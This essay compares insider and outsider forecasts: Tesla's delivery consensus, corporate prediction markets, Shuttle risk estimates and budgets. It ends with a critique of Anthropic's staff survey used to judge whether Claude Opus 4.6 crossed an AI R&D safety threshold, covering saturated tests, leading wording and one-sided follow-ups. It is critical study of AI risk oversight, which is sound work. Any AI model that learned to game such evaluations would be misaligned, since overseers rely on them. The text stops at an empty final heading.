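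Several journalists were suspicious of the first publication. Carroll (2025), in *Tesla expected to deliver 15% fewer vehicles in the fourth quarter*, described it as an attempt to turn the headline from "slump" to "beat". Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Pessimistic Car Sales Estimates in Unusual Move* put Bloomberg's average at 445,061, while CBT News put it at 440,907. Tesla then delivered 418,227 vehicles, 1.1 percent below its own published average and 6.0 percent below the higher Bloomberg figure. Tesla's average was more accurate and also made the shortfall look smaller, so an honest company and a self-interested one would both have had reason to publish it.

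On 1 April 2026, the day before Tesla reported its first-quarter deliveries, Cyprus Mail's *Tesla expected to report dip in quarterly deliveries* (2026) gave Visible Alpha's average forecast as about 368,900 and the average compiled by Tesla as 365,645. RTÉ's *Tesla car deliveries fall below Wall Street expectations* gives the exact Visible Alpha figure, 368,903. Later in April, Mirajkar (2026), writing for S&P Global, reported that Tesla had missed a Visible Alpha consensus of 362,000. Tesla's average was closer to the outcome than the 368,903 figure but further from it than the 362,000 figure.

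According to Electrek's *Tesla (TSLA) publishes Q1 2026 delivery consensus*, prices on the betting site Polymarket implied a 63.5 percent chance of fewer than 350,000 deliveries and a 24 percent chance of 350,000 to 375,000. The result, 358,023, fell in the second range. One result can't show that those odds were wrong, but in this case bettors, who had no need to please Tesla, were too pessimistic.

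In the second quarter, Tesla's average was higher than both vendors' figures. Transport Topics' *Tesla beats forecasts with 480,126 Q2 deliveries* gives Bloomberg's as 396,466, and Asianet Newsable gives Visible Alpha's before the results as 401,000. All three averages were at least 74,000 vehicles too low, so the way Tesla compiled its figure can't have caused most of the error. The analysts had underestimated deliveries by similar amounts. Their forecasts in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Delivery Consensus* had a standard deviation of 14,922, and deliveries exceeded their mean by five times that amount, so their close agreement was not a sign of accuracy.

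*Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 deliveries slip 2% to 486,532, but beat estimates* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the consensus Tesla compiled for the third quarter averaged 461,974 deliveries. That was between Bloomberg's 463,761, reported in The Business Times' *Tesla’s EV sales top estimates with auto business rebounding*, and the 456,896 that NDTV Profit attributes to Visible Alpha. Tesla's deliveries exceeded all three figures. Its public comments beforehand had not been gloomy, since its finance chief had said in July that the company had its largest order backlog since 2023.

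### Whether Tesla set itself a low target

Tesla twice missed the average it had compiled from forecasts and then beat it twice, once by a wide margin. These results don't show that Tesla deliberately kept the average low. An unexpected recovery in sales will make a company beat even a fair average, and an unexpected slump can make it miss one that was too low.

Comparing Tesla's average with an independent one for the same quarter is more informative. Tesla's average was 5.0 percent lower, 0.9 percent lower, 2.4 percent higher and 0.4 percent lower than the independent figures. These are Bloomberg's (the higher one for the fourth quarter of 2025), except in the quarter Bloomberg lacks, where Visible Alpha's 368,903 is used. The mean gap is −1.0 percent with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so it could easily be due to chance. With the other figure in the table for each quarter,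 the mean gap shrinks to −0.2 percent.

Most of the gap comes from the quarter in which Tesla began publishing its average. Over the next three quarters, Tesla's average was 0.4 percent higher than the independent averages. Tesla may have started publishing that December because its average happened to be unusually low, in which case it chose the timing but didn't need to tamper with the average. Four quarters are too few to tell whether this happened.

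Tesla would have had to leave out many of the highest forecasts to produce the December gap by selection alone. Tesla's *Q4 2025 Delivery Consensus* reports a standard deviation of 21,959 for the forecasts it counted, and the higher Bloomberg figure, 445,061, was 22,211 above Tesla's. If the complete set of forecasts was normally distributed around that Bloomberg figure, Tesla would have had to drop roughly the highest 41 percent, or 14 analysts out of 34. With the lower Bloomberg figure, it would have had to drop about 10 out of 30. Tesla counted no more than 24 analysts in any of the next three quarters, so it probably did not have 30 or more to choose from.

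Old forecasts in Bloomberg's average are a more likely explanation. They can shift an average a lot when analysts are changing their views. Before the results for the second quarter of 2025, Visible Alpha's 23 estimates averaged 394,378 deliveries, but RTÉ reports that estimates from the previous month went as low as 360,080. Tesla delivered 384,122, so the lowest of the newer estimates was further off than the average.

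The list of contributors changes. Bank of America, JPMorgan, Truist and Cowen are on Tesla's delivery list for the second quarter of 2026 but not on the one for the fourth quarter of 2025, while Oppenheimer and Cantor Fitzgerald are only on the earlier one. Yet both contributed to Tesla's *Q2 2026 Earnings Consensus*, as did Mizuho and New Street, which are also missing from the delivery list for that quarter. Perhaps these four firms did not forecast deliveries, or sent their forecasts too late. Even if all four had expected deliveries two standard deviations above the mean, including them would have raised Tesla's average by only about 4,600 vehicles, or 1.1 percent.

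Tesla always puts the mean in the main row of its consensus table and the median below it. In the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the median was more than 2,000 vehicles lower than the mean. If Tesla had been trying to lower its target in every way it could, it would have put the median in the main row in those quarters.

Outsiders can't check how Tesla arrived at its numbers because the company names the brokerages but doesn't publish their individual forecasts or the dates of those forecasts. Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 2025* (2025) recorded the first version of the December average, in which 34,848 of the 422,850 vehicles were models other than the Model 3 and Model Y. On 1 January, the day after the quarter ended, Tesla cut the forecast for other models to 17,923 and raised the forecast for the two main models by the same amount, so the total quoted in headlines didn't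 change. Tesla attributed the revision to additional information from brokers. The revised split was closer to the actual deliveries, which included 11,642 other models.

### A test across many companies

To find out whether companies tilt these averages, a researcher would have to compare, for each company and quarter, the average forecast of the analysts the company counted with the average of all analysts who had a current forecast on the same date. She would need many companies that compile their own consensus, and each analyst's dated forecasts from an independent database.

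Suppose the company publishes a consensus sales forecast of 97,000. In the database, the analysts it counted average 98,000, and all the analysts average 100,000. The company's choice of analysts lowered its figure by 2,000, and other choices, such as corrections and definitions, lowered it by another 1,000. The calculation doesn't use actual sales, so a surprise in the results can't affect it.

If the gaps between Tesla's averages and the independent ones are typical, a researcher would need about 37 company-quarters for a 1 percent tilt to be two standard errors from zero. That is more than nine years of data from Tesla alone. Matching the analysts and dates should remove much of the variation, so fewer quarters might be enough.

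A consistently negative gap between the company's average and the independent one would show that company averages tend to be low, but either deliberate lowering or careless methods could cause that. Deliberate lowering should be strongest when managers have most to gain from beating the average, for example before the company sells new shares. It should also produce unusually many cases in which the company narrowly beats its own average but narrowly misses the independent one.

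The researcher would also need the averages that companies compiled but chose not to publish. If companies release their average only when it is lower than the vendors', the published averages will be too low as a group, even if each company compiled its own fairly. Tesla's private emails from before December 2025 would show whether its average was usually lower than Bloomberg's or was unusually low in the quarter when Tesla first published it.

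## When insiders forecast better than outsiders, and when they do worse

Managers' earnings guidance is usually more accurate than the analysts' consensus that preceded it. Lower-level employees may also know things that their superiors don't. A programmer, for example, may realise months before her director does that a product will ship late. Some companies have tried to collect this knowledge by letting employees bet on whether the company will meet its targets.

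Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied this kind of betting at Google, Ford and a basic-materials conglomerate they call Firm X. Their results strongly favor insiders, although Google's markets also showed a clear optimistic bias.

### How the markets worked

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on a future event. Suppose a contract pays 1 if Google adds chat to Gmail by the end of the quarter and nothing otherwise. A price of 0.60 then implies a chance of about 60 percent. An employee who believes the chance is 40 percent expects to profit by selling, and her sale pushes the price down. The price therefore works much like a consensus forecast, except that people who bet more have more influence on it.

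Google opened its prediction markets to all employees. Each quarter, it gave traders equal amounts of play money, then converted their final holdings into raffle tickets for prizes worth $10,000 in total, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Many questions were about whether the company would meet its quarterly objectives. When the answer was a quantity, such as the number of Gmail users, an expert split the possible outcomes into ranges, usually five, that he considered equally likely, and employees traded a contract on each.

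Ford admitted only staff from relevant departments, such as marketing and engineering. They forecast weekly sales of six models and whether focus groups would like proposed features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner. Firm X invited 58 selected employees, 57 of whom took part, and asked them mainly about economic statistics, commodity prices and politics. It offered no prizes but publicised the names of the most successful traders.

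### Accuracy compared with the companies' own experts

In the 2013 draft of their article, Cowgill and Zitzewitz compare market forecasts with expert forecasts made at about the same time. Ford had a professional forecaster for weekly sales. At Google and Firm X, the researchers worked out the expert's median forecast from the ranges or thresholds he had chosen for the contracts.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Market's mean squared error as a share of the expert's | Reduction in typical error | p-value |
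|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, weekly sales | 78 | 0.74 | 14% | 0.104 |
| Google, demand for products | 257 | 0.73 | 15% | 0.00004 |
| Firm X, economic figures (ranges) | 1,330 | 0.92 | 4% | 0.002 |
| Firm X, economic figures (thresholds) | 748 | 0.91 | 5% | 0.002 |

The market had the smaller error in all four comparisons. But the experts also worked for these companies or advised them on the contracts, so the results show that a group of insiders can beat a well-placed individual, not that insiders beat independent experts.

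The Google and Firm X comparisons also gave the employees who traded an advantage over the experts. The employees could see the ranges or thresholds before they traded, so they started with the expert's forecast and could add what they knew. The experts also may not have put much effort into setting the ranges.

Ford's market faced a harder test, because the company used its official sales forecasts to plan purchasing and production and kept them from nearly all the traders. The market's advantage over the official forecasts was about as large as at Google, but with a sample of only 78 it could be due to chance. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimated that the combination of the two forecasts that best fitted actual sales put a weight of 0.67 on the market and 0.38 on the expert, so the expert apparently had information that the market price missed.

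### Optimism about deadlines

Google's traders were most optimistic about whether projects would finish on schedule. After allowing for other pricing errors, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that traders overpriced on-time completion by about 24 percentage points. The bias was smaller for demand and product quality, where it could have been due to chance. On news from outside the company, traders underpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about 11 points.

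*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) had already found this optimism in the same markets. On questions with two possible answers, the one that was better for Google traded at an average of 46 percent but came true only about 20 percent of the time, counting each trade equally. Bad luck probably doesn't explain the gap, because Google's share price more than tripled during the period.

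After a day on which the share price rose by 2 percent more than usual, the optimistic bias in the forecasts was 4.4 points larger. The effect disappeared a day later. A small rise in the share price is little evidence of whether a particular team will meet its deadline. But every employee could see it, so any good mood it caused could shift many forecasts in the same direction.

Newly hired employees were more optimistic than their colleagues. Most had come straight from university, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz suggest that they may have mistaken the company's goals for forecasts. Google advised teams to set objectives they would meet 65 percent of the time, so a newcomer who expected teams to meet nearly all their objectives would have been too optimistic, even though nobody had tried to mislead her. This would be a form of guidance bias, since a published target would have moved her estimate.

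Knowing a project well did not guarantee a good forecast of it. Project team members and their friends made about 10 percent of the trades. They tended to bet on good outcomes, though this was statistically clear only among the friends, and they made no consistent profit. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. They were close enough to be well informed but usually had no personal stake in whether the project looked successful.

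Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that the bias also faded, with optimistic outcomes overpriced by about 21 points when the markets opened in April 2005 and no longer overpriced by September 2007. Traders with good records bet against the optimism and were more likely to return the next quarter. Only 36 percent of all traders returned, so the group changed quickly. The traders were never typical of Google's workforce, since they included more programmers and more subscribers to the company's poker and investing email lists. In this case, self-selection seems to have improved the forecasts, because poor forecasters tended to stop trading.

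Ford's market on car features didn't last long enough for this to happen. In its first fifteen days, traders greatly overestimated the appeal of features that had only lukewarm support among employees. Ford then changed the rules so that contracts paid out according to the final market price rather than the focus groups' reactions, which meant traders could profit by predicting one another instead of customers.

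The 2013 draft describes the error at Ford as optimism, while the abstract of the published article mentions an optimistic bias only at Google. Ford's traders could express optimism only by buying, so the data can't separate optimism from a general preference for buying over selling.

Firm X's markets showed almost no bias. Its employees were not really insiders on most of the questions, because they were forecasting things like unemployment and commodity prices, which did not measure their own or their colleagues' work.

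### What managers did with bad news

A market can uncover bad news only if managers allow it to operate. Google's traders correctly expected the company to keep missing its goal of hiring a senior executive for a new project. After six quarters of failure, an executive joked at a company meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The company changed its plans and filled the post the next quarter.

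Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases at other companies in which senior managers closed or restricted a market after it forecast trouble for a project. One of those projects later failed publicly. Disclosure rules may have been one reason for the managers' decisions, since a forecast that an important project will fail can be inside information that a listed company has to disclose. Google avoided questions about the objectives that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

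The published results therefore come from companies that kept their markets open and from questions managers permitted. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* calls the overall record of corporate markets mixed. Even at Google, the accuracy of forecasts about Gmail users may not carry over to questions the company considered too sensitive to ask.

### Estimates of the risk of losing a Space Shuttle

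Google's traders learned the answers to their questions within three months. NASA's staff got no such feedback on the Space Shuttle, because fatal accidents were rare and the programme had none before Challenger broke apart in January 1986.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. He reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that insiders' estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the lowest.

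He also collected estimates for the main engines alone:

| Source | Chance of mission failure due to the engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

A consensus of the three insider groups would depend heavily on the method of calculation, since their mean estimate is about 1 in 870 but their median is 1 in 10,000. It would also depend on how many managers and engineers were in the panel, so a reader would learn very little from a figure described only as the view of "NASA staff".

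Feynman (1987) described how he got some of these answers. He had asked to meet engineers at Marshall without managers, but managers came too. He asked three engineers and a manager to write down separately the chance that the engines would cause a flight to fail. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager wrote that he could not quantify it, said when pressed that he was 100 percent confident of success, and finally settled on 1 in 100,000. Writing the answers separately kept the engineers from adjusting theirs to what the manager said.

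Feynman based his own estimate on the engines' test record. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new kind of failure in the next 250,000 seconds. Since a mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, that meant a chance of 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known faults that NASA hadn't fixed. He didn't see how anyone could justify a figure hundreds of times lower.

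The range safety officer took a similar approach to the booster rockets. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Allowing for better designs and careful inspection, he estimated the chance of failure at about 1 in 100. This method needed very little inside knowledge. NASA officials rejected the comparison because the earlier rockets had no crew, and argued that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

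### How the estimates compare with the record

NASA lost two Space Shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights between 1981 and 2011, or about one in every 68 flights. With so few accidents, the record is reasonably consistent with any constant risk from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 per flight.

The management figure is far outside that range. If the risk on every flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the probability of exactly two losses was about 24 percent. If it was 1 in 100,000, as management estimated, the probability was less than one in a million. Exactly two losses were therefore about 260,000 times more likely under the engineers' figure.

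Before Challenger's last flight, space shuttles had flown 24 missions without a loss. The chance of such a record was 79 percent if the risk of loss was 1 in 100 per flight, and almost 100 percent if the risk was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated. The 24 successes therefore favoured the managers' figure by less than 1.3 to 1.

Smaller faults provided more informative evidence. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the boosters on several flights before a seal failed on Challenger. Feynman found that officials had treated each safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable, even though the damage showed that the seals weren't working as designed.

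The engineers probably underestimated the risk too. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA study, used three decades of flight experience to recalculate the risk at earlier stages of the programme. Orr (2015) cites it for a risk of 1 in 12 on the first flight. collectSPACE, a space-history website, relays similar NASA figures from the newspaper Florida Today: 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen. If the Florida Today figures are right, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss was about 7 percent, and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was too low by a factor of about ten.

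These later estimates were made with hindsight, including knowledge of what caused both accidents. Many of the engineers' figures also came after Challenger, when the loss may have made them more pessimistic or more willing to speak. The main engines caused neither accident, so the two losses don't show which engine estimate was best. If the risk was 1 in 300 per mission, there was a 64 percent chance that the engines would destroy no vehicle in 135 flights.

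NASA's official risk estimates rose sharply after it lost a crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, NASA put the risk at 1 in 10,000 before Challenger, 1 in 78 immediately afterwards and 1 in 248 by 1996. Even the first figure is ten times the one managers gave Feynman. The 1996 figure is compatible with the shuttle's record after Challenger, since a constant risk of 1 in 248 per flight gives a 36 percent chance of at least one loss in the remaining 110 flights.

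### Why managers and engineers disagreed

Feynman offered two explanations for management's confidence. Managers may have exaggerated to reassure the government and keep the programme funded, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. Anonymity could have helped only in the first case.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes how a pessimistic risk estimate during the Apollo programme reinforced NASA's preference for avoiding numerical risk analysis. NASA instead listed the ways each part could fail and ranked them by their worst consequences. That method can identify a dangerous part, but it doesn't produce a probability that anyone could check against a flight record.

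The Shuttle's software team had a separate group test each program as a sceptical customer would, and everyone treated an error found at that stage as serious. Feynman wrote that the group had found such errors only about six times, and he considered the system excellent. The testers worked in the same programme as the overconfident managers, but their job was to find faults and they saw the result of every test. Feynman did not collect failure probabilities from them, so this is evidence about how well they found problems, not how well they forecast them.

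### Government budgets and toll roads

Officials who forecast their own government's budget are also insiders. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries. On average, governments overestimated their budget balance by 0.2 percent of national income one year ahead, 0.8 percent two years ahead and 1.5 percent three years ahead.

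Finance ministries see tax receipts before anyone else, which may help explain why their one-year forecasts were nearly unbiased. This helps them much less when they forecast three years ahead. An optimistic forecast also lets a government postpone spending cuts or tax rises, and the ministers who approved it may have left office by the time the results arrive.

Frankel found larger biases among euro-area countries, which were subject to a limit on deficits. A government that forecast a deficit above the limit would have had to explain how it would reduce the deficit. It could avoid this with an optimistic growth forecast that brought the projected deficit under the limit. Chile, where independent panels supplied key assumptions, avoided the general optimism. Countries differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the deficit limit or the panels.

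Toll roads allow a closer comparison because different parties pay for the same kind of forecast. A sponsor that wants to build a road needs high traffic forecasts to attract money, while a lender loses money if the traffic doesn't appear. Standard & Poor's, a credit-rating agency, compared forecast and actual traffic in a series of studies beginning in 2002. In its larger samples, first-year traffic averaged about three-quarters of the forecast. In its first study, traffic fell short by roughly a fifth when lenders had commissioned the forecast and by roughly a third when sponsors or others had.

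Consultants who leaned towards the answer their client wanted would produce this difference, but competition for contracts could produce it even if every consultant were honest. Suppose five bidders each obtain an unbiased forecast with a standard deviation of 20 percent, and the one with the highest forecast wins because it can offer the best price. The winning forecast will be about 23 percent too high on average. This is selection bias, because only the winner's forecast is ever tested against real traffic.

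Lenders' forecasts were too high as well. Lenders may have relied on some of the sponsors' information, and they finance only projects that look profitable. Paying for a separate forecast seems to have reduced the bias without removing it.

### Four conditions for a good insider forecast

These cases differ in what the forecasters knew, how soon they learned the outcome, whether they were rewarded for accuracy, and what they stood to lose by giving an unwelcome answer. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

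| Forecast | Private knowledge | Quick feedback | Reward for accuracy | Cost of an unwelcome answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford's sales market | High | Weekly | Small prizes | Low | Probably better than the company's expert |
| Google's markets | High | Quarterly | Small prizes | Low for most traders | Better than experts on demand; too optimistic about deadlines |
| Firm X's markets | Low | Often monthly | Recognition | Low | Almost no bias |
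| Shuttle engineers | High | From tests and faults | Unclear | Moderate | Too low, but far closer than management |
| Shuttle managers | Available but poorly shared | Almost none on fatal accidents | Weak | High | Much too low |
| Official budgets | High one year ahead, lower after that | One to three years | Weak | High | Too optimistic, especially further ahead |
| Toll roads, sponsors | High | Years | Weak | High | Traffic about a third below forecast |
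| Toll roads, lenders | Moderate | Years | Strong | Low | Traffic about a fifth below forecast |

Private knowledge explains the least about when insiders forecast better than outsiders. Google's project teams knew their projects best but made no consistent profit from that knowledge. The range safety officer used a list of old launches to make a much better estimate than NASA's managers did. Knowledge held elsewhere in an organisation also doesn't help a forecaster who never hears about it.

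A simple model shows how the other three conditions interact. Suppose a forecaster's honest estimate is too optimistic by b. She gains g for every unit by which she raises her published forecast, and pays a penalty of k times the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome. The penalty applies only if someone checks the forecast while she can still be held responsible, which happens with probability q. The forecast that serves her best then has a bias of

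b + g/(2qk)

The first term is sincere optimism and the second is deliberate shading. If g is 2 and k is 0.1, the forecaster adds 10 units to her honest estimate when someone always checks, and 100 when someone checks only a tenth of the time. More private knowledge would make her honest estimate more precise, but it wouldn't reduce the shading.

This fits several of the results. A market trader earns as much from a correct bet on failure as from a correct bet on success, so g is near zero and even a small prize discourages shading. A sponsor gains from a high traffic forecast, but a lender does not. Budget forecasts three years ahead are less likely to embarrass the person who made them than shorter-range ones. For a rare accident, q is so small that the penalty hardly restrains anyone, and forecasters can be as reassuring as their audience will accept.

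The model's weakness is that b can be large even when all the incentives are good. Google's traders had prizes for accuracy, results every quarter and little to gain from flattering most projects, yet at first they greatly overestimated the chance of meeting deadlines. The effects of share-price gains and inexperience suggest that much of this optimism was sincere. Quick feedback appears to have reduced it over two and a half years, but forecasters can't get quick feedback on an accident that may never happen.

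Eight cases can't establish how much each condition matters, especially since the conditions tend to occur together and these four were chosen after the results were known. Comparing the same people on different questions avoids some of these problems. Google's markets offered the same prizes and settled within the same quarter whether the question concerned a colleague's deadline or an event outside the company. Traders were too optimistic about the deadlines and too pessimistic about the outside events. Private knowledge can't explain that pattern, since they knew more about the deadlines. They may have wanted to support their colleagues, or they may have found it harder to imagine their own company failing.

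## A staff survey used to judge a capability threshold at Anthropic

Like Google's project teams, the sixteen Anthropic employees who judged Claude Opus 4.6 knew the product well and worked for the company that made it. Anthropic's staff start using its models before the public does. Google's traders were playing for raffle tickets, but Anthropic used its employees' answers to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold.

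### The threshold

Anthropic defined several levels of ability in AI research and development (R&D) in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The survey concerned AI R&D-4, the level at which a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic explained in the system card, the technical report released with each model, that to reach this level a model would have to manage long projects reliably as well as handle most of such a researcher's short tasks.

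Anthropic worries about this level because automated research could speed up AI progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk stop working. A model that crosses the threshold must meet a security standard that Opus 4.6 already met. Anthropic must also identify the main risks from such a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it has reduced them. When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised to write such a report for every more capable model, so it wrote one for Opus 4.6 while maintaining that the model was below the threshold.

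So the survey changed little about the safeguards at release. It mattered more in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the dangers from all the company's models. There, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D "very low" because of Opus 4.6's limited abilities, and the survey was its main evidence of those limits.

### Why the tests no longer settled the question

Anthropic had intended its automated tests to show when a model was below the threshold. A model that fails research tasks lasting a few hours clearly can't do a researcher's job, but one that passes them might still be unable to, because the job also involves weeks of loosely defined work. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the tests, meaning it scored too well for them to show what it couldn't do.

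| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's line |
|---|---|---|
| Hard software problems, a test for a lower threshold | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | More than half |
| Speeding up low-level code for AI calculations | 427 times faster | 300 times faster |
| Small research projects modelled on staff's own work | 0.613 | 0.6 |
| Staff survey | 0 of 16 said yes, by Anthropic's count | None set in advance |

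The 300-fold speed-up represented about 40 hours of expert human work. Opus 4.6 beat it with an experimental scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) but did less than half as well with the standard scaffold. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected models to cross it in the near future.

The scaffold result also shows how hard the survey question was. Staff had to predict what Opus 4.6 could do with three months of improvements to its scaffold and tools, when a single new scaffold had just doubled its performance on one test. They were forecasting the effect of tools that many had presumably never used. Some of their experience was also with versions of the model earlier than the one Anthropic released.

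### What the staff were asked

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles. Anthropic noted that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, so their answers could exaggerate what the model can do elsewhere, but that people with little experience of a model can't judge it well. It did not say how many people it had invited, so outsiders can't tell how much self-selection shaped the panel.

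The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely with improvements, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) made more of the survey's wording public. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was one in a thousand had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49 percent. METR considered this a significant weakness.

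The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 is the stricter level of safeguards, and Anthropic was deciding whether the model needed it. In a bold sentence at the top, Anthropic told staff that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. The main question was in a table, under a heading that asked about abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought that the title, the opening and the heading could all lead staff to understate the model's abilities, but it rated this a minor issue and did not object to telling them the survey's purpose.

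The heading gave management's expectation just before the survey asked employees for their own, so any effect it had was a form of guidance. All sixteen saw the same heading, so a larger panel would have shared any resulting bias.

Anthropic's risk report also omitted the word "modest" from its account of the questionnaire, which had asked staff to consider only "modest" improvements to scaffolding. A person can doubt that modest improvements would be enough and still expect ambitious ones to succeed, as some respondents apparently did. Anthropic states in the system card that none of the sixteen thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job with current or near-future scaffolding, but adds shortly afterward that some thought it could with "sufficiently powerful" scaffolding and tools. Both statements can be true only if those respondents thought such tools were more than three months away.

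### What average the answers allow

The survey didn't collect exact probabilities, but the answers limit what the average could be. Each of the eleven low answers represents a probability between 0 and 50 percent. Anthropic has not published numerical ranges for the two higher answers, but it describes the question as asking about a probability of over 50 percent, which suggests that both represent probabilities between 50 and 100 percent.

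The lowest possible average comes from putting everyone at the bottom of their range:

(11 × 0 + 5 × 50)/16 = 15.6 percent

The highest comes from putting everyone at the top:

(11 × 50 + 5 × 100)/16 = 65.6 percent

After the follow-up, fifteen people were in the lowest category. The remaining person never directly answered the question, so their estimate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

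| Answers | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| First answers: 11 low, 5 high | 15.6% | 65.6% |
| After follow-up: 15 low, 1 unknown | 0% | 53.1% |
| As Anthropic reported them: 16 low | 0% | 50% |

If the two people who thought the model could already do the job were certain of it, the lowest possible average for the first answers rises to 21.9 percent.

These limits are wide because of the answer options, so a larger sample wouldn't narrow them. If a thousand employees all chose the lowest option, their average estimate could still be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. If all sixteen had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic could have reported the same zero out of sixteen. A company deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards would presumably treat a 40 percent chance very differently from a 1 percent chance.

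The table also shows that only the five high answers ruled out a very low average. The eleven low answers were compatible with an average of zero, so once the five were reclassified or set aside, the answers to this question no longer ruled out a very low average.

The sample was also small. Even if the fifteen people with a final answer had been a random sample of Anthropic's technical staff, finding no yes among them would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with up to 18 percent of all technical staff saying yes.

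### The five conversations

Anthropic followed up with all five respondents because several had given answers that seemed to conflict. Some thought the model could replace a researcher but doubted that it could handle a week-long task even with human help, and some reported that it had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic concluded that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

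That explanation is plausible, because "drop-in replacement" can mean a system that does most of a junior researcher's daily tasks, which is much easier than doing the whole job unsupervised for months. Correcting such a misunderstanding makes the survey more accurate.

Anthropic describes no similar conversations with the other eleven. Some of them may have had a harder threshold in mind, or might have become more optimistic on reflection. A company creates the same problem when it checks only the high forecasts in its consensus for mistakes.

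A rough calculation suggests that the one-sided check could easily have hidden one yes, but probably not several. If Anthropic is right that none of the sixteen believed the model could do the job, then five of them, or 31 percent, first gave an answer they didn't stand by. Suppose mistakes in the other direction were equally common. An employee who did believe it would then have had a 31 percent chance of choosing the lowest answer by mistake, and nobody would have asked her again. If there were two such employees, the chance of missing both would have been about 10 percent.

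The error would be larger only if the conversations had pushed people towards the answer the company preferred. METR pointed out that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in direct messages than on a questionnaire. It had no reason to think that Anthropic put strong pressure on any of the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

Anthropic then wrongly wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be a good reason to discard the person's first answer, but not to count a missing answer as a no. METR listed the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, but removed it from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

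### How many yes answers should matter

Anthropic had set no pass mark for this survey. It said only that it broadly expected a model over the threshold to get many yes answers, from staff in most or all parts of its research. Anthropic had used a majority rule for Opus 4.5. The model would count as below the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't automate a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

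An outside critic agreed that Opus 4.5 was very probably below the threshold but objected to using a majority rule to decide. The critic argued that if a quarter of employees thought the model could automate the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could, but it would not change the result under a majority rule.

Bayes' rule shows how a minority can be informative. Suppose that an employee says yes with probability 60 percent if the model really can replace an entry-level researcher, and 10 percent if it can't. If k of sixteen people say yes, and they judge independently, the odds that the model can do the job are multiplied by

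(0.6/0.1)^k × (0.4/0.9)^(16 − k)

The table gives the odds for a reader who began with no view either way. Since colleagues tend to make the same mistakes, the last column treats the sixteen respondents as 2.9 independent people, the effective number if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. This adjustment is approximate.

| Yes answers out of 16 | Odds if all 16 are independent | Odds if they are worth 2.9 people |
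|---|---|---|
| 0 | 430,000 to 1 against | 11 to 1 against |
| 1 | 32,000 to 1 against | 6.6 to 1 against |
| 5 | About even | About even |
| 7 | 190 to 1 in favour | 2.6 to 1 in favour |

Seven yes answers would have satisfied the first part of the majority rule, even though on these assumptions they make it more likely than not that the model has crossed the threshold. The five original yes answers would also have satisfied it, so Anthropic could have reached the same decision under that part of the rule without contacting anyone. But the uncorrected answers would have provided no real evidence for that decision.

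The results are sensitive to the 60 percent figure. Many staff might hesitate to say yes about the first model that could do the job. If only 30 percent would say yes about such a model, five yes answers from independent people would favour the model having crossed the threshold by about 15 to 1.

In the last column, one yes lowers the odds against from 11:1 to 6.6:1, so the person who never answered directly matters more than a one-sixteenth share of the panel might suggest.

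### METR's verdict

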